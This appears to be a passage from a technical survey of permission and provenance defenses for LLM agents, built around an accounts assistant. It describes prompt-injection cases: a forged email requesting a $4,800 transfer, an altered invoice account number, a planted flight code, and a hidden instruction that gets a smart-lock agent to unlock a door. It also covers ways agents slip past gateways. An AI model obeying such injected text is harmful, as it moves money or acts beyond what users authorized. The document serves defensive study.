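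A runtime that checks permissions by inspecting the stack misses untrusted code that has already returned. *Access Control Based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) gives the example of a trusted program that calls an untrusted plug-in to get the name of a temporary file, then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the name of a password file instead. By the time of the deletion, the plug-in is no longer on the stack, so the runtime checks only the trusted program's permissions and allows the password file to be deleted. *History-Based Access Control with Local Policies* (2005) attributes such weaknesses to the stack recording only a fragment of the execution.

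Abadi and Fournet's solution is to keep a running set of current rights and shrink it whenever a piece of code *f* runs:

*D* ← *D* ∩ *S*(*f*)

A return does not undo the update. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary had already proposed, in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (1998), judging a program's requests partly by a selective record of its earlier ones.

In the accounts assistant, let `main` hold {`read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`, `pay`}, and let the function that reads external mail hold {`read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`}. The two rules give these results:

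| Moment | Functions on the stack | Permissions under the stack rule | Permissions under the history rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` starts | `main` | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`, `pay` | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`, `pay` |
| The reader opens an email | `main`, reader | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice` | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice` |
| The reader has returned | `main` | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`, `pay` | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice` |

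If the model proposes `pay` after the reader has returned, the stack rule allows the payment and the history rule refuses it.

The Java plug-in was untrusted code. The assistant's mail reader is the company's own code and may work perfectly, but the company still has to leave `pay` out of the reader's set because of the text the reader brings in.

### Text that stays in the context

An ordinary function often leaves behind only a value when it returns, and a programmer can trace where the program uses it. The mail reader's result stays in the conversation, so the email can influence a call ten steps later. Replacing the conversation with a summary doesn't remove that influence if the model wrote the summary after reading the email.

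The stack rule is therefore a poor fit, because it withholds `pay` only while the reader is on the stack. There is no danger then, since the harness is fetching a message and the model is not choosing anything. By the time the model makes its next choice, the reader has returned and the rule has restored `pay`.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies something close to the history rule by labeling data. FIDES marks each tool result as trusted or untrusted, and a conversation that contains anything untrusted becomes untrusted. The agent then cannot take consequential actions that require a trusted context. FIDES can also store untrusted results in variables, which keeps them out of the conversation and leaves the conversation's label unchanged. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack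 in AgentDojo.

The history rule takes one line in the harness:

`session.rights &= RIGHTS["external_mail_reader"]`

The line has to run before the harness decides whether to allow a call, because some tools read and act in the same call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A check against the rights in force before the call would allow it and record the problem only afterwards. APPA instead computes the restrictions that the call would produce and checks the call against them. A hypothetical `pay_from_email` tool would need the same check.

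The user's rights and the entry point fit into the same calculation. If *U* is the set of permissions that the signed-in person has and *E* is the set for the entry point, then after steps *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the session has

*D* = *U* ∩ *E* ∩ *S*(*f*₁) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*f*ₙ)

The harness then assigns the role that matches *D*. A payment session starts as payer and becomes reader once it has opened external mail.

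### Blocked payments and ways to restore the right

That change of role will often block legitimate tasks. The payment entry point includes `read_mail` so that a user can have the assistant check a supplier's message before paying. Under the history rule, reading one genuine email removes `pay` for the rest of the session.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, in *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007), criticize the rule for this kind of refusal. In their example, a trusted program calls a helper that prints "The program has started" and then opens a file for writing. The helper has no file permissions, so the history rule stops the program from opening the file, even though the helper had no influence on it. If the programmer swaps the two calls, the program works. Similarly, the accounts assistant could pay an invoice and then read the mail, but not the reverse.

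Pistoia and colleagues propose counting only the code that influenced the operation, which they track by attaching permissions to values. This is feasible when the program's instructions show how one value leads to another. In a language model, any text in the context might affect any later output, so agent defenses usually assume that it did. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic defenses reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent.

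One way to recover some of the lost rights is Abadi and Fournet's Accept operation, in which trusted code runs something less trusted, checks the outcome and then restores at most the rights it had before. This is safe only if the check is sound. Pistoia and colleagues describe a trusted logging function that asserts its own right to write files. An untrusted caller can set the name of the log file beforehand and so make the function overwrite any file. Restoring `pay` while the email is still in the model's context would repeat that mistake.

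APPA avoids this by reading the email in a separate branch. The harness starts the branch with a copy of the conversation and its current restrictions. The branch reads the email, loses rights as usual and returns its answer in a form that the main conversation fixed in advance, such as a yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list, but never free text. The harness then discards the branch. The main conversation could receive the email's invoice number, 1043, without containing the email, and it could keep `pay` if the company has decided to trust answers in that form. An attacker can still make the branch return the wrong invoice number, because the form restricts only the kind of answer.

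These recovery methods account for much of APPA's usefulness. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88 percent of a set of corporate tasks. That fell to 56.5 percent without branches and to 35 percent without the suggestions that APPA returns after a refusal. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so the recovery methods did not make the system less safe in these tests.

A person can also restore the right. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items. The user can approve ten separate calls, or endorse the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. Their agent, which plans around the restrictions and can ask for endorsement, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES on AgentDojo. Endorsing the email is quicker, but the user vouches for everything in it, including any instruction they failed to notice.

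### Runtime Authorization Consistency

The rules so far keep a single set of tool permissions, but a session can stay within that set and still go beyond its task. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to find free meeting slots in her calendar without contacting anyone. The assistant also has standing access to her email and messages. After reading the calendar, it searches her email for context, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Each call passes the ordinary permission check, but Alice authorized only the calendar search. The paper calls this authorization drift.

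Its system, Runtime Authorization Consistency (RAC), sits in the controller, the part of the harness that receives tool calls. RAC rebuilds each call as a typed event and accepts only certain sources for each field. Some fields rely on anchors, which are references to the outputs of earlier steps. The controller verifies an anchor by comparing its hash, resource list and format with those of the output the controller itself observed.

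| Field | Accepted source | Not sufficient alone |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The signed-in session | The model's explanation or a tool's text |
| Tool | The controller that receives the call | A description of the tool in prose |
| Action | The tool's manifest, which lists its operations | A label chosen by the agent |
| Resource | Typed arguments and registered identifiers | A mention in free text |
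| Origin of the resource | The grant or a verified anchor | An origin claimed only in text |
| Purpose | A standard term from the grant | A free-form phrase |
| Delegation | The grant and the controller's state | The agent's own claim |
| Conditions | The grant's limits and runtime data | Conditions stated in a prompt |
| Input anchors | Anchors that the controller has verified | Anchors that only a tool has reported |
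| Predecessor | The log of accepted steps, searched by verified anchor | The agent's hint about the earlier step |

If the controller cannot fill a required field from an accepted source, it rejects the call. Otherwise it tests the event *e* with this formula, where *p* is the accepted step that *e* builds on, *G* is the session's grant and *B* is the authority left after *p*:

Consistent(*e*) = LocalAllow(*e*) ∧ ValidOrigin(*e*) ∧ [(*p* = ⊥ ∧ RootOK(*e*, *G*)) ∨ (*p* ≠ ⊥ ∧ ValidLineage(*e*))] ∧ NoMorePermissive(*e*, *B*)

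The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⊥ means that there is no earlier step.

- LocalAllow is the ordinary permission check of the tool or resource.
- ValidOrigin requires every resource in the call to come from the grant or a verified anchor. It is not enough for a bank account or an email thread to exist.
- The part in square brackets establishes where the call gets its authority. An opening call must fit the grant. Any later call must trace back to an accepted step in the same session.
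- NoMorePermissive requires the call to stay within *B* in its action, resources, purpose, delegation and conditions.

After an accepted call, RAC intersects *B* with a profile of what may follow that step. This applies Abadi and Fournet's update to resources and purposes as well as actions. If nobody has written a narrower profile for a step, *B* doesn't change. For example, reading external mail would remove `pay` only if the company had excluded it from the mail reader's profile.

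### RAC's results and assumptions

The RAC paper introduces a benchmark of 1,248 workflows, of which 1,008 contain a call that the controller should block. It compares RAC with simpler checks.

| Check | Missed blocks out of 1,008 |
|---|---|
| No workflow check | 1,008 |
| The grant, checked only at entry | 841 |
| Fixed list of allowed tools | 789 |
| Resources from the grant and accepted steps | 624 |
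| Tool list and resource history together | 509 |
| RAC | 0 |

The correct answers came from the same specification that RAC implements, so RAC's zero misses mainly show that the program follows its specification. The other checks' misses are more informative. The accounts assistant's entry-point table is most like the fixed list of tools. It catches calls to forbidden tools but cannot detect a change of purpose or a false claim about an earlier step.

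A further test used 300 plans written by a language model that had no information about RAC. The researchers kept only decisions whose correct answer followed from explicit facts about the tool calls. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 unsafe calls it reached (92.8 percent), while the best simpler check blocked 163 of 237 (68.8 percent). Neither blocked a legitimate call in this subset. Most of RAC's 16 misses came from plans that referred to earlier notes whose trust status was incomplete in the replayed data. This test provides better evidence than the first benchmark, although leaving out the ambiguous decisions probably made the task easier.

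The check is also fast, taking a median of 0.118 milliseconds per step with all records in memory. In a trial with a real file server, RAC stopped nine unsafe calls before they reached the server.

These results depend on a correct grant. If the company accidentally includes `pay` in the grant for inbox summaries, RAC will enforce the incorrect grant. *AC4A* (2026), another permission system for agents, has the same limitation. It treats the permissions it receives as correct and can keep an agent within them, but it cannot ensure that the agent takes the correct action.

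RAC also assumes that the controller checks every sensitive action. Kodathala found that this assumption failed in tests of two agent runtimes that still had their own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. For the accounts assistant, only the code behind the check should therefore have access to the bank's credentials.

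Finally, the prototype allows each call only one predecessor. A payment that takes its amount from an invoice record and its authorization from a separate approval record would have two predecessors, so RAC would block it even if both records were genuine. The company would need a rule for combining the two steps, and a cautious rule would keep only the authority that both leave available.

### The emailed payment during an inbox summary

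An employee with payment rights asks for a digest of the supplier mail. The harness verifies the employee's request, opens the session at the inbox entry point and loads a grant to read supplier mail and look up invoices. The model opens several messages, including the one from the false finance controller, and the harness adds each `read_mail` call to the path. The model then proposes a payment of $4,800 to the new account, with `acting_as` set to "payer".

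The harness builds this event:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The signed request |
| Entry point | Inbox summary | The session record |
| Action | Transfer money | The manifest for `pay` |
| Resource | The new bank account | The call's argument, with no accepted origin |
| Purpose | Summarize supplier mail | The grant |
| Earlier steps | `read_mail`, including external mail | The log of accepted calls |
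| Role | reader | Computed from the user, entry point and earlier steps |

The event has no field for `acting_as`. The harness can keep the value in the audit log, where it may help someone investigate the attack, but the role function never reads it.

The employee's rights include `pay`, but the sets for the inbox entry point and the external-mail reader do not. The intersection of these sets is {`read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`}, so the session gets the reader role, and the harness refuses the payment before contacting the bank.

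If a misconfigured bank connection accepted payments from any of the assistant's sessions, LocalAllow would be true, but RAC's other conditions would still fail. The grant covers neither the transfer nor the new account, and a sentence in an email is not an accepted origin for either.

The harness returns an error to the model and writes the refusal to the audit log. The path still ends with the last accepted `read_mail`, so the model cannot cite the attempted payment as an earlier approval. If the model tries again with a more persuasive explanation, the harness refuses again because the fields that determine the role have not changed.

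The digest can still mention the request, and the employee can phone the finance controller to check it. If the request turns out to be genuine, the employee can open a payment session, where the path contains no external mail and the role is payer. That role permits a transfer but does not establish that the account number belongs to the supplier.

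## Adding the origin of each argument

A user with payment rights opens a payment session and types "Pay invoice 1043". The model looks up the invoice and proposes a call to `pay` with the amount and account number it found there. Payer is the right role, because the user may make payments, the entry point allows payments, and the session has opened no external mail. But the company had imported this invoice from a PDF in which an attacker had replaced the supplier's account number with their own.

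The payment passes every check described so far, including RAC's verified anchors, which confirm only that `lookup_invoice` returned this number. To catch the altered invoice, the harness needs a condition on the arguments as well as the role. For a call to tool *t* with arguments *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ, it could require

Allow = (*t* ∈ *P*(*r*)) ∧ (*O*(*v*ᵢ) ⊆ *A*ᵢ for every *i*)

Here *P*(*r*) is the set of permissions of role *r*, *O*(*v*ᵢ) is the set of sources that contributed to the value *v*ᵢ, and *A*ᵢ is the set of sources the company accepts for the *i*th argument. The company has to choose each *A*ᵢ, and the harness has to determine each *O*(*v*ᵢ).

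### Which arguments need a trusted origin

Different arguments of the same call need different accepted sources. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A monitor that gives one verdict on the whole call must either block the email or let the page's content change who receives it.

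The PACT system sorts arguments by what they do. A target, such as a recipient, web address or bank account, directs the call. Content, such as a summary, is material the call carries. The other types are commands, credentials, selectors (which pick an object) and control flags. For `pay`, the account number is a target and the payment reference is content. The amount doesn't fit any type neatly, but the company should treat it as strictly as a target.

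PACT ranks sources from trusted constants down through the user and tool outputs to external content. When a new value combines two others, it inherits the sources of both and the lower of their trust levels:

merge(⟨*O*₁, τ₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, τ₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)⟩

Ordinary processing can therefore never remove a source or raise a value's trust level.

When the researchers supplied the correct origins by hand, PACT made no errors on 17 scenarios. When software had to infer the origins on 20 real tools, it got 77.4 percent of them right. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped all 27 injection tasks with each of three models and completed 38 to 46 percent of the ordinary tasks, compared with 46 to 60 percent for the same models without a defense. The undefended models had already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks, so these runs are better evidence of the drop in completed tasks than of the gain in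 security. The rule is easy to enforce, and most of the difficulty is in finding the origins.

### Following a value through a model

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs produce an output, but a model can turn any input into any output. It might copy an account number exactly, join it from two fragments, or choose a recipient because of a sentence it never repeats. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) points out that a monitor with access only to tool inputs and outputs cannot observe how the model arrived at its output.

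Strictly, the question is whether the account number would have been different if the model had not read the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, notes that the answer to such a counterfactual question cannot be determined from an ordinary log. Someone has to rerun the task without the input or track the flow of information. The survey also distinguishes between provenance records that the runtime writes as it works, records that a model or a person infers afterwards, and records that the agent declares. Declared records are the weakest, since an agent can cite a passage that it did not use.

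Two systems from 2025 avoid much of the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. CaMeL works in three steps:

1. One model sees the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs a value from an untrusted document, a second, quarantined model extracts it.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before every tool call.

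The interpreter can follow an account number from the invoice to `pay` because the plan is ordinary code. FIDES can do something similar with text it stores in a labeled variable.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It does much worse when the plan has to change based on what the agent reads; in the MetaPermit tests, it failed every open-ended task. CaMeL and FIDES also both depend on correct labels at the start, and the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled tool results as trusted.

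Agent-Sentry, PACE, AuthGraph and Conflux, all from 2026, let the planning model read untrusted text. They find the origins of its arguments in other ways.

### Agent-Sentry: asking the agent for its sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) has the agent report where each argument came from. The harness adds instructions to the system prompt and two required fields to each argument. One field gives the source, either the user's request or an earlier call, and the other records whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. The harness removes these fields before the tool runs and uses them to build a graph of the session.

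Part of the path record is therefore model-stated. The harness observed which calls ran, but the agent supplied the links between them, and injected text could affect what it reports. Three layers of checks allow for this:

1. A classifier compares the call with patterns from earlier runs and returns allow, block or ambiguous. It is either a trained model or a set of rules built from eleven hand-written detectors. It also tests the agent's report against the recorded text. If the agent claims to have copied an account number from the user's request, the request should contain that number. The classifier also searches earlier untrusted results for the value, and treats a source it cannot identify as unknown.
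2. An ambiguous call goes to a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. This layer allows a known value if it also has a trusted source that contains it.
3. A language model judges whatever remains. It gets the user's request, the call, the reported sources and short excerpts from the untrusted text.

In the paper's headline result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 percent of successful injections and allowed 95.1 percent of benign runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The introduction gives the benign figure as 95.4 percent, but the abstract and results table both give 95.1. Both headline rates come from rules that the researchers fitted and tested on the same recorded runs. On runs held out from the fitting, the rules blocked 93.2 percent of attacks and allowed 87.1 percent of benign runs. A company should expect results closer to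 the held-out ones, with about one benign run in eight blocked instead of one in twenty.

The agents ran on models such as Qwen 3.5-35B and GPT-4o-mini, and the attacks used standard wordings from existing benchmarks, so the tests reveal little about an attack that tells the agent which source to report. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-checks reduce but do not eliminate the dependence on the agent's report. The rule-based classifier also allows any call that matches none of its rules, which is a risky default for a payment tool.

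The language model in the third layer matters more than its position suggests, because it decided 31 percent of actions in the rule-based version on the researchers' own larger benchmark. When they tested the model alone with a less carefully tuned prompt, the share of attacks it blocked fell from 95.4 to 75.5 percent.

One of the paper's examples resembles invoice 1043. A user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number that the system has never seen. The first two layers classify the call as ambiguous. The judge should allow a number from the ordinary text of the bill and block one from an instruction such as "use this account instead". Invoice 1043, as altered, has a wrong number in the usual place and no instruction, and the paper acknowledges that the judge won't reliably block such a convincing fake.

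### PACE: matching values in the host

The host program can also look for the sources itself. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, the host handles each proposed call as follows:

1. It freezes the arguments, so that the agent cannot change them between the check and the call.
2. It compares each argument with the values it has recorded during the session. A match links the argument to that value's history. Without a match, the host creates a new entry.
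3. A path check looks for a recorded route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, and proposes an action that cuts the route. For a payment, that usually means blocking the call.
4. An effect check compares what the call would do with a capability compiled from the user's authenticated request. The capability limits the purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and text generated by the model cannot widen it.

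This record doesn't depend on what the agent reports about its sources. But a match can fail when the model rewrites a value, and the paper's guarantee doesn't cover strings the model has recomposed. If an attacker's email gave an account number in two pieces and the model joined them, the host might find no link to the email. A payment system could therefore refuse any account number without a match.

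The paper describes a certified version and a more permissive evaluated version. The certified version must keep the cut that the path check requires, and it rechecks any call it has altered. The evaluated version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, release some low-impact calls that fail an authorization condition, and make predefined repairs without a final recheck. The proofs therefore do not cover everything the evaluated version did in the tests.

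An experiment with Qwen-3.8-27B on part of AgentDojo shows why the researchers relaxed it:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check alone | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check alone | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full evaluated version | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check treats tool results as untrusted, so on its own it stops most useful work along with the attacks. In this test, the effect check stopped just as many attacks while blocking much less useful work. Most of the measured security seems to come from limiting calls to what the user requested rather than from tracing values.

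On the full benchmark, the researchers reported results for the most successful group of attacks against each model. PACE lowered the success rate of these attacks from 100 to 8.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 99.8 to 5.1 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48 percent to zero with Qwen-3.8-27B. Task completion fell by less than three percentage points with each model. The researchers also searched for attacks that adapt to the defense. These attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in 21 of 30 cases and against PACE in none. However, all 30 targets lay outside the user's request, unlike the payment of invoice 1043, which the user did ask for.

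### AuthGraph: a specification from the user's request

An account number with a known origin still needs a rule about which origins are acceptable. AuthGraph, which Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, introduce, writes that rule separately for each task:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the expected calls and, for each sensitive argument, which tools may supply the value. It has read no tool results at this point, so injected text cannot influence the specification.
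2. Another model turns the actual run into a graph of inputs and calls. Injected text can mislead this model, so the final check of each value uses the original tool results and not the model's summaries.
3. A checker compares the run with the specification. It looks for unexpected tools and searches for each sensitive value in the results of the permitted ones.

In the paper's example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel. The specification requires the flight code to come from `search_flights`, but an attacker has planted the code EVIL-123 in a hotel listing. If the agent books EVIL-123, it calls the right tool with an argument from the wrong source. For the accounts assistant, a specification could require the account number to come from `lookup_invoice`. A number that appears only in an email would then fail the search.

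With GPT-4o-mini running the agent, AuthGraph reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 0.17 to 0.01 and task completion from 0.73 to 0.69. With GPT-4o, attack success fell from 0.40 to 0.01, but only to 0.18 without the check on argument origins. This is fairly direct evidence that checking origins adds protection beyond a check on tool names. Task completion dropped more on AgentDyn, from 0.50 to 0.37 with GPT-4o-mini.

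Comparisons between these papers need some caution because each team ran its competitors' systems in its own setup. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the AuthGraph paper reports that CaMeL completed 48 percent of ordinary tasks, while Fan and colleagues report 31 percent.

AuthGraph also has two weak points in its use of models. First, for open-ended tasks, the planner can extend the specification after reading a tool result, so injected text can influence the extension, although only within a fixed list of tools. Second, when the text search fails, a model makes the final decision. The published prompt tells the model to allow the value unless it can quote an injected instruction to use it, and not to count "I cannot trace this value" as evidence. Read literally, this prompt could let EVIL-123 through, because the permitted flight results contain no such instruction. A payment system should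 refuse the value when the search fails.

The altered invoice is outside AuthGraph's scope, and the paper explains why with a short argument. Let π(*t*) be the sequence of tools in a run *t*, together with the type of source for each argument. For a run with a genuine invoice and a run with an altered one,

π(*t*_genuine) = π(*t*_altered)

Any check that depends only on π must return the same verdict for both runs. The paper adds that a user who directs an agent to a document has chosen to trust that document, so the agent has not exceeded its authority even if the document is false. This definition of authority is reasonable, but the company would still lose the money.

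### Conflux: checking everyone behind an action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, follow people and not individual values. A principal is a user or agent that can author information. Conflux records the principals behind everything an execution has read, and allows an action only if each of them has permission for it. For execution *e* and action *a*,

*DC*(*e*, *a*) = *PC*(*e*) ∪ *Prov*(*a*)

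where *PC*(*e*) contains the authors of the execution's inputs and *Prov*(*a*) contains the authors of the action's sensitive arguments. Conflux requires *P*(*u*, *a*), meaning that principal *u* may perform *a*, for every *u* in *DC*(*e*, *a*). It refuses the action if any author is unknown.

For example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Conflux allows the update only if both Ava and Ben are permitted to make it. This resembles the history rule for code, but uses each person's permissions instead of each function's. Because the rule covers every input, the harness does not have to work out which one the model used.

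The protection depends on complete records of authorship. Let *A*(*d*) be the recorded authors of a document *d*, and Src(*d*) the documents it came from. Conflux requires

∪ *A*(*d*′) ⊆ *A*(*d*), over every *d*′ in Src(*d*)

so that copying a text cannot remove its author. Suppose a clerk copies the attacker's PDF into the invoice database, and the new record names only the clerk. The attacker then disappears from the calculation, and the payment goes through. If the record does include the outside author, Conflux blocks the payment, but it also blocks payment of genuine invoices, because suppliers have no right to make transfers from the company's account. For some tasks, the agent can act before it reads the outsider's text, but here it needs the invoice to know whom to pay.

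Conflux includes a proof that no action exceeds the permissions of any recorded principal if the records and the enforcement are correct. The proof covers only permission to act, so it does not establish that a recipient or an amount is safe. Conflux has no attack success rate comparable to those of the other systems, because the available AgentDojo runs used small models and only read data.

### The altered invoice under each system

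The published rules suggest these results for an invoice payment:

| System | Account number from an email | Account number from an altered invoice | Account number from a genuine invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | Blocks if the judge spots an instruction | Probably allows | Usually allows |
| PACE, certified version | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| AuthGraph, strict search | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
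| Conflux, outside authors recorded | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

None of them reliably separates the last two columns. The two invoices have the same origin and differ only in the account number, which makes them a good matched pair for a test. To tell them apart, the harness needs information that did not come from the invoice.

### Endorsement

Endorsement is a decision by a trusted person or procedure to let an untrusted value serve a particular purpose. Narisetty and colleagues connect it to Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. Under one version of that model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level and cannot change anything at a higher level, and endorsement is the only approved way to return to a higher level.

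The simplest form is to ask the user. But frequent requests cause approval fatigue, and an attacker can try to deceive the user as well as the model. For invoice 1043, the assistant might ask, "Pay 2,350 dollars to the account ending in 7731?" If the attacker supplied the invoice, a careful employee who opens it will find 7731 there, so the confirmation helps only if the employee checks the number against a source the attacker did not supply.

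A trusted lookup can make that comparison. PACT provides for one with a certificate that has four parts:

*d* = (*r*, *s*, ρ, τ_max)

The certificate lists the check that failed (*r*), the procedure used to endorse the value (*s*), the type of argument it covers (ρ) and the highest trust level it can confer (τ_max). It endorses one value for one type of argument, which is much narrower than endorsing a whole email. The value's original sources stay on record.

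The design is sensible but has little experimental support. In PACT's controlled tests, the rules for each type of argument already allowed all the legitimate calls, so adding certificates could not improve the result.

In Conflux, by contrast, endorsement can change the recorded authors of a piece of information but cannot give anyone a new permission. If an employee with payment rights reviewed an invoice and took responsibility for it, the company could record that employee as the invoice's author. The payment would then pass, but its safety would depend entirely on how well the employee checked the account.

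### Paying invoice 1043 with a supplier register

Suppose the company keeps a register with the bank account and phone number of each supplier. Only a few employees can change it. The assistant can't write to it, and neither can the program that imports invoices. The harness handles the payment like this:

1. The user asks the assistant to pay invoice 1043, and `lookup_invoice` returns a record for Acme.
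2. The model proposes a payment of 2,350 dollars to the account ending in 7731.
3. The role check passes, because the session has the payer role.
4. The harness matches the account number to the invoice record. The record came from an outside document, which is not an accepted source for a payment target.
5. The harness finds the company's own purchase order for the invoice, takes the supplier's identifier from it and looks up that supplier in the register.

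It then compares each sensitive value with a source the attacker did not write:

| Value | Invoice record | Trusted source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Acme | Purchase order: Acme | Accept |
| Amount | 2,350 dollars | Purchase order: 2,350 dollars | Accept |
| Account | Ends in 7731 | Register: ends in 0192 | Refuse |

The supplier's identifier has to come from the purchase order because the register shows only whether an account belongs to a given supplier. If the identifier and the account both came from the invoice, an attacker who was a registered supplier could enter their own name and account, and the two would match. The amount needs its own check because an attacker could leave the account alone and inflate the total.

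The company could go further and remove the account number from the model's control. The `pay` tool would accept only an invoice number, and its code would fetch the account from the register. This resembles Quarkslab's repair, in which the tool took the patient number from the login session. With this change, the assistant would pay the account ending in 0192 but would not detect the altered invoice, so the code should still compare the invoice's account number with the register's and report any difference.

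The register adds work because payments to a supplier have to wait until someone enters its details, both when the supplier is new and when it changes banks.

With the comparison in place, the harness refuses the transfer and shows the user both account numbers. The user calls Acme on the phone number in the register, not the one on the invoice. If Acme has changed banks, an authorized employee updates the register, and the user can request the payment again. If it hasn't, the company has found the fraud before losing any money.

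The same attacker might have targeted the register first, using a forged letter to persuade an employee to enter the new account there. Both numbers would then end in 7731, and the payment would go through.

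## Passing a role to sub-agents and outside services

To check an invoice, the accounts assistant has to read a document that a stranger may have written, and it doesn't need the right to pay while it reads. It could hand the check to a sub-agent, a separate model session with its own context and tools. In the payment session for invoice 1043, the main agent would start a sub-agent with the instruction "check this invoice". The sub-agent would read the record and the attached PDF and report anything odd. The harness would still compare the account number with the supplier register before any payment.

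A new sub-agent has no signed-in user and no earlier calls, so the harness can't compute the sub-agent's role from its own path. The harness has to decide what carries over from the session that started the sub-agent. A similar problem arises when the assistant calls an outside service, such as an agent run by the bank, because that service can't read the harness's log.

### Copied, fixed and derived roles

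The simplest way to give a sub-agent a role is to copy its parent's. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this behavior in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all 45 runs, covering three permission modes of each product, a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. With a copied role, the invoice checker would hold `pay` while it reads the attacker's PDF.

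The company could instead assign a fixed role to each kind of agent. Anthropic lets developers list the tools for each kind of sub-agent, and a sub-agent without a list inherits every tool available to sub-agents. A fixed list stops the checker from calling `pay`, but an agent gets the same tools no matter who started it. If the company also had a sub-agent with the fixed role of payer, an inbox-summary session could start it and ask for the 4,800-dollar transfer.

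Ji, Wu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework for cooperating agents, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). A web search agent from an outside developer contained a hidden instruction to have the front door unlocked. It had no tool to unlock the door, so it messaged the smart lock agent, which unlocked it. The smart lock agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

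The coding agent OpenCode mixes these approaches. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a child session inherits only its parent's deny rules. *AuthorityLens* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, a child of the standard Build agent can't edit the to-do list or start further sub-agents, but can still edit files and run shell commands. So it could do much of the damage its parent could.

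The remaining choice is to derive a smaller role from the parent's for each task.

### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may shrink at each step and never grow. For a set of tool permissions, this means

*D*_child ⊆ *D*_parent

The harness can guarantee that a sub-agent starts with no permissions its parent lacks by computing *D*_child = *D*_parent ∩ *T*, where *D* is the set of tools an agent may use and *T* is the set of tools the task needs. *D*_parent has to be the parent's current permissions, not the ones it started with. Otherwise a session that lost `pay` by opening external mail could regain it by starting a sub-agent.

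Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, extend the rule beyond tools. Their grants also limit the purpose of the work, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the places it may send data (sinks) and how many more times it may delegate. A child grant *G*_c is valid under a parent grant *G*_p only if

- purpose(*G*_c) ⪯ purpose(*G*_p)
- labels(*G*_c) ⊆ labels(*G*_p)
- operations(*G*_c) ⊆ operations(*G*_p)
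- sinks(*G*_c) ⊆ sinks(*G*_p)
- depth(*G*_c) < depth(*G*_p)

The symbol ⪯ means "the same as, or a part of". For the invoice check, the two grants could look like this:

| | Main agent | Invoice checker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay an invoice | Pay an invoice / check it |
| Data | Open invoices | Invoice 1043 |
| Tools | `read_mail`, `lookup_invoice`, `pay` | `lookup_invoice` |
| Sinks | The user, the checker, the bank | The main agent |
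| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

The table as written breaks the rule in one place, because the checker reports to the main agent, which isn't among the main agent's own sinks. A strict subset test would reject the checker before it started, so the company has to add an entry for messages within the session to both grants.

With that corrected, an instruction in the PDF to call `pay` has no effect on the bank, because the checker's set doesn't include the tool. The checker can't start a payment sub-agent either, because its depth is zero. If the user cancels the payment, the harness revokes the main agent's grant and every grant derived from it. Otherwise, a sub-agent waiting in a queue might start work on a task the user has already cancelled.

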